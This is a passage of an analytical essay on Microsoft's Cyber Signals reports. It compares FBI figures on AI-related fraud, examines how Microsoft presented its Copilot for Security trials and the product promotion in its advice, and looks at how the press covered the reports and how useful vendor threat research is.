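The FBI's figures come from complaints that the public submits to its Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3), which publishes yearly totals. The latest edition, the FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), records just over a million complaints and losses of $20.9 billion, up 26% from 2024. It lists AI-related complaints separately, with 22,364 complaints (2.2% of the total) and $893 million in losses (4.3%).

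The table compares the crime types closest to those in Microsoft's reports, along with investment and romance scams. The closest match for fake shops is "non-payment or non-delivery", though that also covers sellers whose customers never paid.

| Crime type | All reported losses, 2025 | Losses in AI-related complaints | AI-related share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment | $8,649 million | $632 million | 7.3% |
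| Business email compromise | $3,047 million | $30 million | 1.0% |
| Tech and customer support | $2,135 million | $19 million | 0.9% |
| Confidence and romance | $929 million | $19 million | 2.0% |
| Non-payment or non-delivery | $503 million | $4 million | 0.7% |
| Employment | $363 million | $13 million | 3.5% |

Issue 9 does not cover investment scams, which account for about 71% of the AI-related losses. The three types of fraud it does cover account for about 4% combined. Tech-support fraud cost victims more than $2 billion with little reported use of AI, which fits what Microsoft saw of Storm-1811.

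These shares are rough. The FBI labels a complaint "AI related" if it mentions AI. A deepfake victim would count, but so presumably would someone who paid for a worthless "AI trading robot". Someone who received an email written by a chatbot usually wouldn't know to mention AI. The breakdown by crime type is also incomplete. Its entries add up to only about 13,500 complaints and $799 million, and the FBI doesn't explain the difference alongside the tables.

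The FBI tends to think that AI is undercounted. It argues that the gap between the $632 million and the more than $8 billion in total investment losses shows that many victims don't realise AI was involved. Many probably don't, but the gap can't show this, because it could be just as large if most of those scams had used no AI.

Voice cloning accounts for a small share of reported losses so far. The FBI put 2025 losses from "distress" scams, in which a caller imitates a relative in trouble, at over $5 million. Criminals also use cloned voices in investment and business fraud, so the full cost is higher, but the FBI gives no separate total for those cases. It did not label AI-related fraud in its 2023 and 2024 figures, so the 2025 losses can't be compared with earlier years.

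## How the series combines threat reporting with marketing, and how the press has used it

The security snapshot in the February 2024 issue has three large percentages, all about Copilot for Security, Microsoft's AI assistant for security analysts. Microsoft reported that people using it were 44% more accurate and 26% faster, and that 90% wanted to use it again for the same task. Microsoft was then testing the product with customers and put it on sale less than seven weeks later. The number on the cover, 2.5 billion AI-driven detections a day, is also about Microsoft's own protection, and none of these figures shows how attackers use AI.

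### The Copilot trials

The three percentages come from a randomised trial of the assistant that Microsoft's Office of the Chief Economist ran with 149 people. In both the introduction and the snapshot, Microsoft wrote that the assistant helped analysts "regardless of their expertise level", but in the small print on the last page it described the participants as "security novices" with basic IT skills. An earlier Windows Central article, *Microsoft's Security Copilot is helping cyber responders be 73% more accurate*, gave the same 44% and 26% as results for "new in career" analysts, so the qualification was already public when Microsoft left it out of the main text of Issue 6.

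Microsoft ran a second trial, on 147 security professionals, in December 2023 and January 2024. *Randomized Controlled Trial for Copilot for Security*, a Microsoft white paper by Edelman, Bono and colleagues (2024), reports the results of both trials. The table compares people who had the assistant with people who didn't.

| Measure | Novices | Professionals |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on multiple-choice questions | 35% higher | 7% higher |
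| Time for all tasks, at equal accuracy | 26% less | 23% less |
| Accuracy in choosing a response to the attack | 43% higher | 1% higher (not statistically significant) |
| Time to choose a response, at equal accuracy | 19% less (not statistically significant) | 26% more |
| Key facts in a written summary, out of 15 | 10.6 against 5.9 | 7.0 against 4.7 |
| Wanted the assistant next time | 93% | 97% |

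The second trial supports a weaker version of the claim in Issue 6. Professionals also worked faster overall, but their accuracy rose only slightly, so the 44% figure doesn't apply to them. They also took longer to choose a response. Edelman and colleagues thought this was probably because the assistant often needed more than 20 seconds to open, which matters more in a short task.

The 44% figure may not have been the best one for novices either. Microsoft printed it in February 2024, but the white paper, dated January 2024, reports an accuracy gain of 35% for them. Edelman and colleagues explained that they had changed their rules for cleaning the data since circulating a draft in November 2023.

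Issue 6 also doesn't explain the 26% figure. The economists estimated how long people without the assistant would have needed to match the accuracy of those with it. The novices without it actually finished only five minutes later, partly because many gave up and guessed. Novices with the assistant believed it had saved them 38 minutes, about seven times the actual difference. Their wish to use it again is therefore good evidence that they liked it, but weaker evidence of how much it helped.

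Edelman and colleagues acknowledged that the tasks were "closely linked to Copilot's capabilities" and expected smaller gains in real work. Participants could paste the assistant's summary of the attack into their answers, which a language model then graded by counting key facts. Nobody had asked that model to check for unsupported claims, a serious omission in a test of software that sometimes makes things up. On the multiple-choice questions, novices with the assistant scored 9.67 out of 15, while professionals without it scored 9.07. It seems more likely that the questions mostly tested what the assistant puts on the screen than that it can replace years of experience.

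In March 2024, Microsoft cited the second trial when it announced the product's release, calling the gains "truly amazing". Microsoft's infographic *Speed, Accuracy and Sentiment Gains you can get with Copilot* called the results "astounding" and listed three tasks that professionals had finished faster, but left out the one they had finished more slowly. However, outsiders know about these problems only because Microsoft also published the white paper. Few other figures in Cyber Signals are documented in that much detail.

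Microsoft has kept running such trials. Bono (2025), a Microsoft employee who also worked on the earlier ones, tested an AI agent that sorts reported phishing emails and found that it made analysts' verdicts 77% more accurate. In a product blog post, Microsoft (2026) cited "independent randomized controlled studies" for the same 77% improvement with the same agent. If Bono's trial is one of those studies, they were not all independent of Microsoft.

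### The recommendations in Issue 9

Issue 9, on AI-powered fraud, has two lists headed "Recommendations", with seven items in total. Five of them name a Microsoft product or feature.

| Recommendation | Microsoft product or feature named |
|---|---|
| Strengthen login checks for employers on job platforms | Verified ID in Microsoft Entra ID |
| Use deepfake detection on job interviews | None |
| Be wary of websites and job listings that seem too good to be true | Typo protection in Microsoft Edge |
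| Don't give personal or payment details to unverified sources | None |
| Use Remote Help for internal tech support | Remote Help |
| Digital Fingerprinting | Digital Fingerprinting |
| Blocking full control requests | Quick Assist |

The last two recommendations only describe protections Microsoft has already built, and they give the reader nothing to do. The issue also has eight tips for shoppers and job seekers, which are mostly free of promotion. Only one names a Microsoft service, LinkedIn, and it also names a competitor, Glassdoor.

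Microsoft could hardly warn people about the misuse of Quick Assist without naming it, but its recommendation of Remote Help is closer to a sales pitch. Criminals had abused a program that Microsoft provides with Windows, and Microsoft responded by recommending a product from Intune, its range for managing company devices. The seven recommendations treat other companies' services less favorably, mentioning WhatsApp and personal Gmail accounts only as warning signs, though a recruiter with a free Outlook address would deserve just as much suspicion.

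The February 2024 issue is less product-heavy. Of its nine pieces of advice, two name a Microsoft product (Copilot for Security and Teams), and a third recommends conditional access policies, which Microsoft offers through Entra. The other six are general, such as keeping a record of how employees use language models.

### Arrangements for journalists

On the Cyber Signals page of its news site, Microsoft describes the series as useful to security executives and says it provides "key data and insights for members of the press". The page also has a section for images from the latest edition. In the page's preview of the fraud issue, Microsoft promises to cover its "milestones in combating fraud and abuse" and give details of the protections in Windows, Teams, Bing and Edge.

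The public PDF of Issue 6 still has the word "EMBARGOED" on its first page. Under an embargo, journalists see material early on condition that they publish nothing before an agreed time. One link in the PDF leads to the preview version of a Microsoft blog post, so Microsoft presumably prepared the file before the post was published and never corrected it. Reuters had also interviewed executives from Microsoft and OpenAI before the release.

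Embargoes are routine in technology journalism. They let the company choose when stories are published, but also give reporters time to read the material and call people who might disagree with it.

### Two kinds of scepticism

The most openly sceptical early article came from Biometric Update, which covered the launch in 2022. It called Cyber Signals a "marketing publication" and "e-collateral", a term for digital sales material. It pointed out that Microsoft had taken more than $10 billion in security revenue in 2020 and had "long suffered reputational damage from exploits". But it repeated Microsoft's figures, including the 22% for strong authentication, without questioning them. Its only other source was research from Beyond Identity, which also sells authentication products.

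The Associated Press did more in February 2024, when Bajak (2024), in *Microsoft says Iran, North Korea, Russia and China are beginning to use generative AI*, reported that Microsoft had invested billions of dollars in OpenAI and quoted four people from outside the two companies. Gary McGraw, who helped found the Berryville Institute of Machine Learning and has long worked in computer security, asked why Microsoft didn't build more secure models "instead of selling defensive tools for a problem they are helping to create". This is a fair question, since Microsoft used Copilot figures in Issue 6 to promote an AI security product while warning of attackers using AI. More secure models would only partly solve the problem, though, because attackers can switch to models that no company controls, as Emerald Sleet had done by 2026.

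The story also quoted Amit Yoran, chief executive of the security company Tenable, who said that "of course" bad actors were using language models. Like Microsoft, Tenable sells security products, so Yoran had a commercial interest too. Another quotation came from Edward Amoroso, a professor at New York University, who thought the threat might not be immediately obvious but expected the technology to become one of the most powerful weapons of every state's military. The story also cited Jen Easterly, who led the American government's cybersecurity agency and had told Congress the previous April that China and AI were the two "epoch-defining" threats.

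Fortune's copy of the story is timestamped 7:49 a.m. Eastern, which is 4:49 a.m. at Microsoft's headquarters. The Associated Press had probably also seen the material in advance and used the extra time to find critics, unless Fortune added the critics' quotations later without updating the timestamp.

Bajak also wrote that the activity came "chiefly" from Iran and North Korea and "to a lesser extent" from Russia and China. Neither Issue 6 nor Microsoft's technical post ranks the countries. Microsoft may have given the ranking to the Associated Press directly, but the story doesn't give a source for it, and the companies published no counts that could support it. Euronews ran a version of the story, *Microsoft says Iran, North Korea, China and Russia starting to use generative AI*, with the same ranking and quotations from the same four people.

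### How trade sites covered Issue 9

Three articles about the fraud issue mostly restated what Microsoft had written (AI News, 2025; SecurityBrief UK, *AI-powered scams surge online as Microsoft blocks USD $4bn*, 2025; MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, *AI-Driven Scams Surge as Microsoft Blocks $4 Billion in Fraud Attempts*). None quoted anyone outside the company or mentioned that Microsoft had seen no AI in the Storm-1811 attacks, which is probably the most surprising fact in an issue about AI-powered fraud.

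Only some of the press's small additions to Issue 9 were improvements. AI News usefully noted that many browsers, not just Edge, protect against mistyped addresses. But it also described shopping and job scams as "leading", though Microsoft hadn't ranked the types of fraud. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East reported a "surge" in business email compromise, citing Microsoft's figure of 35 million attempts, which dates from 2022–23 and the fourth issue. It also attributed to Issue 9 a sentence about AI equipping both defenders and attackers that doesn't appear there.

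SecurityBrief UK seems to have worked from separate press material. Some of the advice it quoted is worded differently from the issue, and its warning about personal details refers to a British National Insurance number where Issue 9 has an American Social Security number. Several of the quoted tips are also missing the words that introduced them. One tip for job seekers now begins "To provide personal or financial information", the opposite of what Microsoft meant. The same article appeared on two sister sites as *AI-powered scams surge online as Microsoft blocks USD $4bn*, once credited to ChannelLife New Zealand (2025) and once under the byline of Watson (2025), so someone searching for coverage would find three copies of one report.

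Microsoft's $4 billion total covers fraud of every kind, but MSPoweruser's headline, *Microsoft used AI to defend against AI-powered scams worth $4 billion*, attributed all of it to AI-powered scams. SecurityBrief UK, MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East and CDO Magazine, with *GenAI Scams Surge* (2025), put a surge in AI scams next to the $4 billion. These headlines didn't quite say that the $4 billion measured the surge, but many readers will have assumed it did. Issue 9 gives no figure for growth in AI scams. Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft Thwarts $4bn in Fraud Attempts* and Greenberg's *Microsoft Thwarted $4BN in Fraud* were accurate.

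These are only a few articles, mainly from trade sites, and other journalists may have taken more care. Microsoft also made the mistake easy by putting the $4 billion total at the top of an issue called "AI-powered deception". It has since reused the total in a marketing document, which lists it with the blocked sign-ups under "Harnessing AI-powered defence".

### Whether reports from security companies are worth having

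The best argument for reports like these is that the companies hold evidence no university or newspaper can collect, and they can act on it. Almost nobody outside Microsoft and OpenAI could have connected a set of AI accounts with Russian military intelligence. OpenAI closed the accounts it identified in 2024, and Microsoft suspended accounts linked to Storm-1811. The advice is also free, and much of it, such as using multifactor authentication, is sound whichever company's software readers buy.

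Some research supports the wider value of such reporting. *A Case-Control Measurement Study of OSINT Source Effectiveness for Critical Infrastructure Defense* (Emeksiz, Khatiwala and colleagues, 2026) looked for public information linked to each of 54 confirmed attacks on services such as energy and healthcare. Research by security companies provided it for 42 of the attacks, more than any other type of source, followed by alerts from the US government's cyber emergency team, with 15.

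That result makes the companies look somewhat better than they should. Emeksiz and colleagues grouped many firms into one category, counted some information that came out only after an attack, and left out attacks that had no linked public information by the day of the attack. They also checked 12 serious software flaws or warnings with no publicly reported attack, and the companies had published on four of them. The study is still decent evidence that public research from vendors can help defenders, though it concerns detailed technical findings more than eight-page briefings for executives. It also cites Bouwman and colleagues, who found an overlap of only 2.5% to 4% between vendors. Each company evidently sees things that the others miss, so losing one vendor's reports would leave a real gap.

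The main objection is that companies choose what to publish with customers in mind. Maschmeyer, Deibert and Lindsay, in *A tale of two cybers*, tested this on 629 commercial threat reports from 2009 to 2018. They expected companies to favour unusual techniques, well-known attackers and victims who could afford security products, and therefore to neglect civil society groups such as activists, journalists and charities. Only 82 reports (13%) discussed a threat to civil society, and 22 made it their main subject.

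The 13% figure proves little by itself, because nobody knows what share of all attacks hit civil society. The evidence on APT28, the group Microsoft calls Forest Blizzard, is more persuasive. Maschmeyer and colleagues found 57 commercial reports on the group, and only 15 mentioned civil society. Yet according to the security company SecureWorks, activists, journalists and charities made up 36% of the targets in one of the group's phishing campaigns.

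Maschmeyer and colleagues said their data could not establish the cause. Companies may also see fewer attacks on activists because activists rarely buy their products. Deibert directs the Citizen Lab, a university group whose investigations supplied the three case studies. The paper calls for more funding for independent research of that kind, though the researchers acknowledged that such groups have their own bias towards civil society. There is no known published reply to the paper.

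Cyber Signals only partly fits the pattern. The five groups in Issue 6 came from Russia, North Korea, Iran and China, the four countries that Maschmeyer and colleagues expected American companies to emphasise. Microsoft's technical post described an attempt to lure prominent feminists to a website, but Microsoft left this out of the version for executives. That version did mention that Charcoal Typhoon targets people who oppose China's policies. Issue 9 also gave a lot of space to job seekers, who are not an obvious market for security software.

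Outsiders also can't check most of the figures. *Assessing the ROI of Cyber Threat Intelligence*, a 2025 paper, found that vendors had sponsored much of the research on whether threat intelligence is worth its cost. It concluded that this did not necessarily invalidate the data but that the data needed careful scrutiny, which is hard when a report gives a total with no breakdown.

*Sex, Lies and Cyber-crime Surveys*, written years earlier by Microsoft researchers Florêncio and Herley, showed that most survey estimates of cybercrime losses depended on a few very large, unverified answers, sometimes only one or two. The $4 billion comes from Microsoft's records rather than a survey, but a few enormous attempts could still make up most of it, and readers can't check this without a breakdown.
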